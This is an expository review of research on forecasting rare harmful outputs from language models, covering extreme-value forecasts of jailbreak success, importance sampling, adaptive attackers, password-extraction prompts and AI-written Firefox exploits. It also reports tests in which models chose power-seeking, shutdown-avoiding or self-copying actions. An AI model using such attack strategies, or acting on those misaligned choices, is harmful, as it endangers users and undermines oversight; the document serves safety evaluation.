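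| Level exceeded by one query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

The forecast for one query in 100,000 is therefore about 0.02. An attacker who found that query and repeated it 35 times would have an even chance of getting the harmful response. If we instead assumed that the probability itself rises tenfold at each step, we would forecast 0.1 for one query in 100,000 and 10 for one in ten million, but a probability can't exceed 1.

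The same line gives two other measures of risk. One is how common a given elicitation probability is, which is found by solving for n. Queries that produce the behaviour at least half the time would be about one in 100 billion, but this estimate extrapolates the line far beyond any range in which Jones and colleagues tested it.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single response. With 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% alone would produce 0.54 harmful responses on average, and there would be a 42% chance of at least one. That is far higher than the 2% chance that a single response to a one-in-100,000 query is harmful. Many small risks can therefore add up to a large one even when no query reliably produces a harmful response.

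### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information and had a model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit each one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

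The baseline for the Gumbel-tail method is a log-normal fit, which treats the scores of all the evaluation queries as normally distributed. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
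|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, which is large for a forecast that might inform a release decision. The forecast of the highest probability was still within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

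The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can give a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even the exact value of Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a level that one query in n exceeds on average. Jones and colleagues consider 50% the mark of an unbiased method. By either standard, the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

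These tests measured the probability of particular words. For the highest elicitation probability and the aggregate risk, the researchers chose one sentence containing the harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. For the share of queries above a threshold, they used the probability of one key word, given the sentence up to that point. Both methods take little compute, because the probability of a given text can be calculated without generating it many times. But a model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so the probability of any one of them understates the real risk.

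A smaller test came closer to actual misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted the share that contained the key word anywhere. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest share in larger sets of 1,000 to 10,000. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when they assumed the highest share would be no higher in the larger set than in the evaluation set. When the highest share rose from below one half in the evaluation set to above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

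This is encouraging, but the range was shorter than in the main tests. The probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for errors of several powers of ten. A response that contains the key word may still be useless.

#### Misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary use, with no attacker. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model to make it, say, a sales or medical assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one. The misaligned actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned action.

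The Gumbel-tail method forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Its advantage was much smaller in the more useful cases, where no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The errors in those cases were 14 and 18 percentage points. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. The Gumbel-tail method was far better at forecasting how often a prompt would make the model choose the misaligned action. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal fit.

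A model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do as an agent. Still, the result suggests that the method does not depend on adversarial queries.

#### Choosing where to search

Safety testers could also use the forecasts to decide how to look for harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who wants to find the most effective query and can generate either many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a more expensive one. Following the forecasts would have led the tester to the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

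### Measuring small elicitation probabilities

Repeated sampling is an expensive way to measure a probability of one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a response. With k samples x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

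$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful.

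Angell and colleagues also found that elicitation probabilities are very sensitive to wording. They had a model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the open model Phi-4, the estimated probability was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most effective of 25 paraphrases. When differences are this large, a few queries can account for most of the risk, and testing one version of each request will often miss them.

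To forecast the worst case, the researchers estimated the risk of 30% of the paraphrased queries and predicted how likely the riskiest of the rest was to exceed various risk levels. The predictions were accurate, but there were only about 2.3 times as many of these unseen queries as evaluated ones, which made the test much easier than the forecasts from 1,000 queries to 90,000.

### Forecasting the best of many attempts

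Evaluators can apply similar reasoning to repeated attempts at one task if each attempt gets a score. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) forecasts the highest reward-model score among N attempts from a much smaller number of attempts, m. The forecast assumes that the top 20% of scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, whatever the remaining scores look like.

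They fit that tail to the top 10% of the scores, to stay clear of the boundary. In a normal distribution, the top tenth of values has a mean of μ + 1.755σ and a standard deviation of 0.411σ. Measuring these two numbers therefore gives μ and σ, and the forecast is

$$\text{expected best score}=\mu+\sigma E(N),$$

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

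Suppose the top ten of 100 attempts have a mean score of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.82. If all the scores follow a normal distribution, its mean μ and standard deviation σ are both about 2. The expected best score is then 7.0 for 100 attempts, 8.5 for 1,000 and 9.7 for 10,000. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, and its maximum over N attempts grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of log N.

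Li and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, the error is at most proportional to √(log N/m), plus a term that quickly vanishes as N grows. The forecast therefore worsens slowly as N increases. Their evidence for the assumption comes from only eleven partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, all written by one small model. They examined 5,000 scores for each of two solutions, then checked the other nine. The top 20% of scores closely followed a normal tail, even where the rest were lopsided or had several peaks.

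In their main experiments, they used the forecasts to guide a search and did not check how accurate the forecasts were. The model wrote several openings to a solution, and the search spent most of its attempts on the opening with the highest forecast. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this raised the small model's total score from 92.9 to 120.2 with 1,000 attempts per problem. With 500 attempts, it scored 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing the opening with the best average score. The forecasts therefore contained information that the averages did not, even though each forecast used only the top two to seven scores. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, later used the same assumption to train models for best-of-N selection, and noted that other tail shapes could be assumed instead.

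An answer with a higher reward can still be wrong. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) found, as Yano and colleagues did, that best-of-N selection can get worse with more attempts when the reward model is imperfect.

For a safety test, the forecast would be most useful if success meant reaching a known score. Suppose that in the example above an attempt succeeds when it scores at least 9. Even if none of the 100 attempts came close, the fitted tail implies a success rate of about one in 4,300, which gives roughly a 20% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and 90% within 10,000. The estimate is fragile because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be off by a quarter, and values of σ from 1.5 to 2.5 would imply success rates from about one in 46,000 to one in 1,250.

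### Responses to queries and the solving of hard tasks

Jones and colleagues forecast how a model responds to queries, not whether it can solve a hard task after many attempts. In their misuse tests, the model already had the information, but it was uncertain whether some query would get past its refusal training. Breaking into a network or designing a working pathogen also requires ability, so a model may fail even if it doesn't refuse.

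The same mathematics could be applied to tasks, with tasks in place of queries and success rates in place of elicitation probabilities. The forecast would then describe the easiest of many tasks. This is relevant to an attacker who would accept any vulnerable target out of thousands, but it does not give the success rate on one particular hard target.

Success rates for long attacks are also hard to measure. A developer can calculate the probability of a known sentence directly, but an attack that takes hundreds of steps can succeed in many different ways, so the developer has to count successes instead. If a task has none, its estimated success rate is zero and its score ψ is minus infinity, so no line can be fitted through it. Jones and colleagues met this problem when they sampled responses. If fewer than ten queries had produced the key word after 100 responses each, they raised the number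 of responses per query to 500. A dangerous-capability evaluation in which every attempt fails would need some measure of partial progress instead, such as the number of stages an agent completed.

No one seems to have published a test of extreme value forecasts on dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest work uses other methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint government tests in which hacking agents made ten attempts at each task and Bayesian statistical models extrapolated the results to more attempts. Wei and colleagues calculated pass@k on hacking tasks directly from the attempts they ran. Extreme value forecasts would be straightforward to test on tasks that models sometimes solve, by scoring partial progress in the first 100 attempts, forecasting the success rate from those scores, and comparing the forecast with the result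 of several thousand more attempts.

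## Where extreme value forecasts go wrong

The Gumbel-tail method draws a straight line through the ten highest risk scores in a test and extends it to rarer queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this assumes the tail stays straight beyond the data and the test set contains every kind of input that produces the worst cases.

If the tail bends, a straight-line forecast can be too low or too high. In the earlier example, one value in 100 from the heavy tail (ξ = 0.5) exceeds 10, and one in 1,000 exceeds 14.3. A straight line through those two points forecasts a level of 27 at one in a million, but the true level is 208. For the tail with an upper limit (ξ = −0.5), the same procedure forecasts 15.5, but the true level is 12.0.

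The second assumption can fail even if the tail looks straight. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual encoding that a model's refusal training never covered, and such a query gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, but a million queries after release will contain about ten. The worked forecast in the previous section gave the riskiest of a million queries about a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, but the real figure would be 90%.

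The test data contain none of the encoded queries, so a better curve would not help. Holding back part of the test set to check the forecast would not help either, because that part almost certainly lacks them too. An evaluator would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one encoded query.

### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into three main parts:

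$$\text{forecast}-\text{highest actual score}\approx\text{noise}+\text{curvature}-\text{missing input types}.$$

A positive total means the forecast was too high. The approximation works for tails that are close to straight, but for very heavy tails and tails with a hard limit, the remaining error can be as large as the noise.

The noise comes from having only a few scores to fit. The forecasts usually err towards over-prediction because the method misplaces the top scores on the rarity scale. With 1,000 test queries, it treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event and the tenth highest as roughly one in 100. But the line uses the logarithm of rarity, and on that scale the highest score is on average a one-in-1,780 event, while the tenth is about one in 105. The method therefore underestimates how much rarer the highest score is than the tenth, so the line climbs too steeply and over-predicts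 more the further it is extended.

Let s be the rise in score when the number of queries grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). With ten fitted scores and an exactly straight tail, the forecast is too high by an average of 0.8s for a tenfold extrapolation, 1.5s for a hundredfold one and 2.3s for a thousandfold one. In the worked forecast, s is about 0.125, so going from 1,000 queries to 100,000, the average forecast score would correspond to a probability of about 0.05 and the average highest score to about 0.03. This agrees with the red-teaming experiment by Jones and colleagues, where forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations.

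A different rule for placing the scores can remove this average bias but not the scatter around it. Schwarzer and Niekum argue against keeping the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of fitted scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They would rather make the forecast accurate and then add a margin of known size.

Curvature pushes the forecast up when the tail is lighter than exponential and down when it is heavier. Missing input types can only push it down. If a risky type makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that m test inputs miss it and N deployment inputs include it is

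$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

For the encoded queries, with m = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, this comes to 99%.

#### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested which error dominates in practice using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the dataset by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, six from Qwen3 and five from Gemma 3, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

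With 44 test prompts, the forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from Gemma 3 models (1 billion and 27 billion parameters), and neither model family showed a steady trend with parameter count.

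This test is harsh because it uses only 44 prompts, less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used, and because picking each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. An offensive first word is also a poor proxy for serious harm. But the prompts were real, and nobody had deliberately added a rare, risky type of prompt.

Other scores on WildChat gave errors in the opposite direction. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including the length of the reply and its toxicity. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that several of these scores have a ceiling, which would flatten the real tail while the line keeps rising. For a similar offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and far too high with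 25,000. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a forecast at one test size by subtracting the bias measured at another.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test part and a large deployment part, and forecast the deployment part's highest scores from the test part. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error, and repeat with new splits.

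A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In an early version of the training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk score.

The main language-model experiment was a game in which a small Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret. Most of the attacking prompts came from templates, but an algorithm had optimised 0.32% of the prompts to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised prompt, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords that the model had not been trained on. In a second experiment, in which an agent crossed a grid with rare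 traps, training cut the error by a factor of 14.

These factors refer to squared errors, so the errors themselves shrank by less. In the password game, where the researchers measured errors in powers of ten, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before the improvement and about 1.8 after it. In the grid, training the agent to perform better improved the forecast as much as the new method did (15 times). The new method did better there only after a further correction fitted to the training tasks, with a factor of 52 compared with 26.

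The first attempt at training on real prompts improved the forecasts, but the models the researchers checked no longer gave usable replies. Most replies were just asterisks. The researchers had included a penalty to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, but they had applied it to the wrong token. A gentler version of the training, with the penalty on the right token, left the model answering 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. It improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts and cut the overall squared error by a factor of 3.2, enough to reduce a typical error from two powers of ten to about 1.1.

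#### What the training guarantees when inputs change

One experiment tested a shift in the kind of attack by putting only the mildest password-game prompts in the test sets and only the other kinds in the deployment sets. Before training, this shift raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 5,000. Training reduced the squared error to 0.455, which corresponds to a factor of about 4.7.

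However, the training data included the same shift, so the model had already seen the kinds of attack that would appear in deployment. The experiment shows that a developer can prepare for a change they expect, but Schwarzer and Niekum did not test an unexpected one.

They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures while their worst cases lie arbitrarily far apart. The proof adds a tiny share of very risky inputs to one set, such as two in a million for a deployment of a million inputs. A developer who confirms that real traffic closely resembles the test set on average has therefore learned little about the most dangerous queries in that traffic.

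### Five checks on the shape of a tail

The Gumbel-tail method sets the shape parameter, ξ, to zero instead of estimating it. One could try to check that choice against the data, or claim that one model has a heavier tail than another. Zhou shows how easily such claims go wrong, and proposes five checks for a comparison of two models:

1. Their average scores are practically equal.
2. Their average scores within the worst tenth are also practically equal.
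3. Each model has enough scores above the threshold.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution fits those scores.
5. The estimate of ξ barely changes at nearby thresholds.

The first two checks rule out cases where simpler statistics already tell the models apart and shape adds nothing. Each of the other three caught a false result in Zhou's own data.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a small Qwen model with a copy whose inputs had random noise added. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, an apparent effect of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the effect shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed the test of fit, so passing it did not show that the estimate was reliable.

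The number of scores above the threshold that each model needs is at least

$$n\ge\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2},$$

where Δξ is the difference to detect, and the two z values come from the normal distribution and set the risks of a false alarm and a miss. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84. For ξ near zero, the formula becomes 15.7/(Δξ)², which gives the 1,570 scores mentioned earlier for a difference of 0.1. If the threshold keeps the top 5% of scores, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model. A difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, when detecting a difference of 0.28 at ξ around 0.8 takes about 650.

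The figure of 31,400 prompts is a minimum because Zhou also requires that the two confidence intervals not overlap and that the estimated difference exceed 0.1. In simulations with 1,570 scores per model, a true difference of 0.1 met these stricter rules only about 46% of the time.

#### Scores that cannot exceed 1

As the previous section described, Zhou's toxicity probabilities gave misleading estimates of ξ until Zhou converted them to log-odds. Mistral-Nemo produced many very toxic responses that scored just below 1, and its estimate depended heavily on the threshold. The top 5% of scores gave ξ = 1.2, an extremely heavy tail, whereas the top 1% gave ξ = −1.01, which would mean a hard upper limit on the scores.

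Even on the log-odds scale, one choice of threshold produced a false result. With the threshold set at the top 3%, two of the models appeared to differ by 0.139, enough to pass every check except the last. The difference depended on an estimate that changed too much at neighbouring thresholds.

The corrected tails were close to the Gumbel family, which mildly supports fixing ξ at zero. For two of the four models, the confidence interval for ξ lay slightly below zero, and a straight line tends to over-predict such tails. But Zhou scored one response per prompt for toxicity, whereas Jones and colleagues compared elicitation probabilities on a double-logarithmic scale. Zhou also chose the 1% threshold after seeing that it passed the test of fit. A second score, based on each response's improbability under another model, failed that test for every model at all three thresholds reported. A developer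 with 1,000 queries cannot determine whether zero is the right value of ξ for a new model, because the top 5% would give 50 scores and an uncertainty in ξ of about ±0.28.

### Sampling rare failures directly

Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation. The previous section described it for a model's responses to a fixed query. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied it to inputs, to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token when the model always picks its most likely token.

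The researchers used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and inputs made of random tokens drawn from eight specified distributions. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, usually too few for ordinary sampling to produce the event even once.

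The importance sampling methods favour inputs that push the model towards the target token, then give each one a smaller weight to compensate. The other approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from it, without searching for an input that produces the target token. The best version of this approach splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records would yield about four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

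Importance sampling still has to find at least one input that triggers the event. If it finds none, it usually estimates the probability as zero, as it would for a safe model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this happens often for the rarest events. Their alternative reaches the event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the token, then varies them. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the patterns, the estimated probability is one in a million.

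The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their method beat the pairing method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the pairing method could score better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore reasonably choose the pairing method even though it is less accurate.

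#### Harmful responses from larger models

Angell and colleagues worked with more realistic models and requests. They first gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each. Between one response and 10,000, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few responses per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

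Another model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of responses grows. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. Some of the rise may therefore come from false positives, although differences between the models suggest that not all of it does.

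When the researchers compared importance sampling with ordinary sampling, they left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harm, so the comparison gives little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates. Nobody has confirmed an estimate as small as five in a trillion by direct sampling. The experiments also covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. Extending the method to conversations would require a model of how users reply.

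Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. A harmful paragraph can stay on the evaluator's computer, but an agent with access to real systems could do damage during the test.

Even with a perfect estimate for each query, the forecast depends on the second assumption. Importance sampling over responses measures the risk of the queries an evaluator already has. Importance sampling over inputs can find rarer queries, but only within a distribution the evaluator has specified.

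### When the inputs change

Inputs change over time even when nobody is trying to cause harm. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated examples, including news questions, patents and medical papers. They used each model's accuracy on examples from one period to predict its accuracy on examples from a later period. The predictions got worse as the test data aged, and the largest errors grew the most. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the test data aged from one month to twelve.

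Using only the latest year's score, instead of an average over all past years, cut the average error by about a third, which is some reason to repeat forecasts of dangerous behaviour with recent queries. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could update risk forecasts during deployment as new queries arrive. However, the scores measured accuracy, so they do not show how quickly a forecast of dangerous behaviour goes out of date.

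A developer can adjust the forecast if they can put an upper bound on how much more common risky queries will be in deployment than in testing. Suppose that queries scoring above any high threshold are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the developer can then forecast for ρn queries instead of n. With ρ = 100, the developer would forecast for 100 million queries when deployment will have a million, which raises the worked example's figure from 0.05 to 0.19. The adjustment fails if the test distribution contains no queries of the risky type, because no finite ρ is then large enough.

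#### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, with every query drawn independently from the same source, but real attackers reuse queries that work. In the worked forecast, about one query in 100,000 has a 2% chance of producing a harmful response. If someone finds and shares that query and it makes up 1% of the next 100,000 queries, those 1,000 uses alone would produce about 20 harmful responses, compared with about half a response from the riskiest 1% of queries in the original calculation.

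Attackers can also improve a query step by step. In the worked forecast, going from 1,000 independent queries to a million takes three tenfold steps. Suppose ten rewrites of the best query so far improve it as much as one tenfold step. An attacker who has already tried 1,000 queries would then need only 30 more to reach the level forecast for a million. Real rewrites may help more or less, but the paraphrases Angell and colleagues tested often changed a request's risk by several powers of ten, even though they weren't designed to make it more effective.

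In the password game, the mildest prompts always had less than a 0.7% chance of extracting a password from the untrained model. Prompts that an algorithm had optimised against the same model had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. A tail fitted to the mildest prompts therefore contains little information about the optimised ones.

Evaluators can run such searches themselves, but Jones and colleagues note that a search may look in the wrong place or find failures too rare to occur in normal use. Treating a whole attack campaign, including its rewriting and feedback, as a single draw could keep the statistics valid. Separate campaigns by different teams would be closer to independent than the queries within one campaign. But campaigns are expensive, so an evaluator might have 20 of them instead of 1,000 queries. Even if all 20 failed, the success rate could still be 14% per campaign.

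## What rare successes say about later models

The forecasts so far are for one model given more attempts. A developer also has to plan for the next model, which may succeed on its first attempt at tasks the current model solves once in hundreds of attempts. If that happens often, the current model's pass@k is a rough forecast of a later model's pass@1, and a rare success in a safety test is an early warning.

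### How training makes rare successes common

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning against a verifier. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. The success rate before training therefore limits what training can reinforce. The table assumes groups of eight attempts and 15 passes through the training problems.

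| Success rate before training | Chance of a success in one group of eight | Chance of a success in 15 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1.2% |

This kind of training can pick up a solution that the model finds once in 100 attempts, but it will usually miss one that the model finds once in 10,000. It can also lose solutions, which studies cited in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attribute to small groups, in which rare successes seldom appear, and to training favouring approaches that were already common.

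In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how open models performed on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model could solve when given repeated attempts.

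In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, training moved many problems from a low success rate to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved.

These results suggest that pass@k before training is closer to an upper limit on pass@1 after training than to an estimate of it. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms and tested the resulting models on 821 olympiad-style problems. For every algorithm, using the original model's pass@256 as the forecast would have overestimated the trained model's pass@1 by more than 40 percentage points.

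The forecast works better on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before a short training run but solved afterward. Within 64 attempts, the untrained model solved all 29. However, it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these successes were not rare. The sample also included only problems on which training worked.

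### Longer training and stricter scoring

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, and later experiments suggest it sometimes does. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training. During the first pass through the data, pass@1 rose and success at the largest k fell sharply, but after that both rose slowly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model in stages until it could solve every puzzle in one family.

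The newest evidence that training expands the set of problems a model can solve comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. It also did better with eight attempts than the starting model with 256. But the gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, and the starting model could still have a 1.2% success rate on a problem it failed 256 times.

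*MATH-Beyond* (2025) ran a stricter test, using only problems that the starting model had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. Three small models with further training each solved fewer than 10% of these problems within 1,024 attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter model solved 21%. Some of these successes may still be due to luck. A starting model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing its first 1,024 attempts, and would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem in another 1,024 without further training.

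Training seems to expand a model's abilities very little on standard mathematics. *What Outcome RL Buys* cites a count in which 0% to 1% of the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500 could be solved only by the trained model, with up to 1,024 attempts. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long training expanded a model's abilities most where the starting model was weak. Dangerous tasks that current models nearly always fail may be more like that case than like standard mathematics. If so, today's pass@k would be a less reliable upper limit on what later models can do.

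Developers can also train models to make more varied attempts. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) first trained models to succeed at least once in k attempts, then to succeed on a single attempt. The second stage substantially raised the single-attempt success rate (pass@1).

Another objection to Yue and colleagues is that lucky guesses accumulate over many attempts, so a base model's lead at large k could come from wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A stricter measure counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were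 five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model.

Those samples are small, but programming tasks show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Stricter scoring would also reduce the base model's lead less than one might expect. If only half of its correct answers had sound reasoning, it would still reach the same pass@k with about twice as many attempts.

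A new generation of models usually differs from the last by more than extra reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised success at every k they tested. Those solutions may include ones the weaker model would never have sampled. Larger models and new training data can also add abilities. On FrontierMath, later models solved many problems that GPT-5 had failed 32 times. No published study seems to compare pass@k for one generation with pass@1 for the next, task by task.

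### Two successes in Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits.

A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits on a formal version of the test and gained partial control of the program in 29 more trials. Anthropic's system card for the model describes 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes.

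Ben Asher and colleagues give no exact number for Opus 4.6's original runs. *Firefox 147*, an online transcription of Anthropic's results, gives a success rate of 0.8% (two in 250) for the formal version. It is unclear whether these are the same two successes as in the original runs.

The test left out much of a real attack. Every trial began with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the models did not have to discover a flaw. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, without the browser's layers of defence, including the sandbox that normally confines a compromised page. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and according to Help Net Security nobody has independently replicated it.

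Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes also used the same two flaws, whichever crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed them, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, a page of the same transcription. The 181 successes are therefore more like repeated success on one task than success on 50 different tasks.

That makes them a fairly good test of whether a rare success becomes routine. If Opus 4.6's true success rate was 0.8%, it would have needed about 160 attempts to match Mythos Preview's chance of succeeding in one. But two successes in 250 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 2.9%, so Opus 4.6 could have needed as few as 45 attempts or as many as 1,300.

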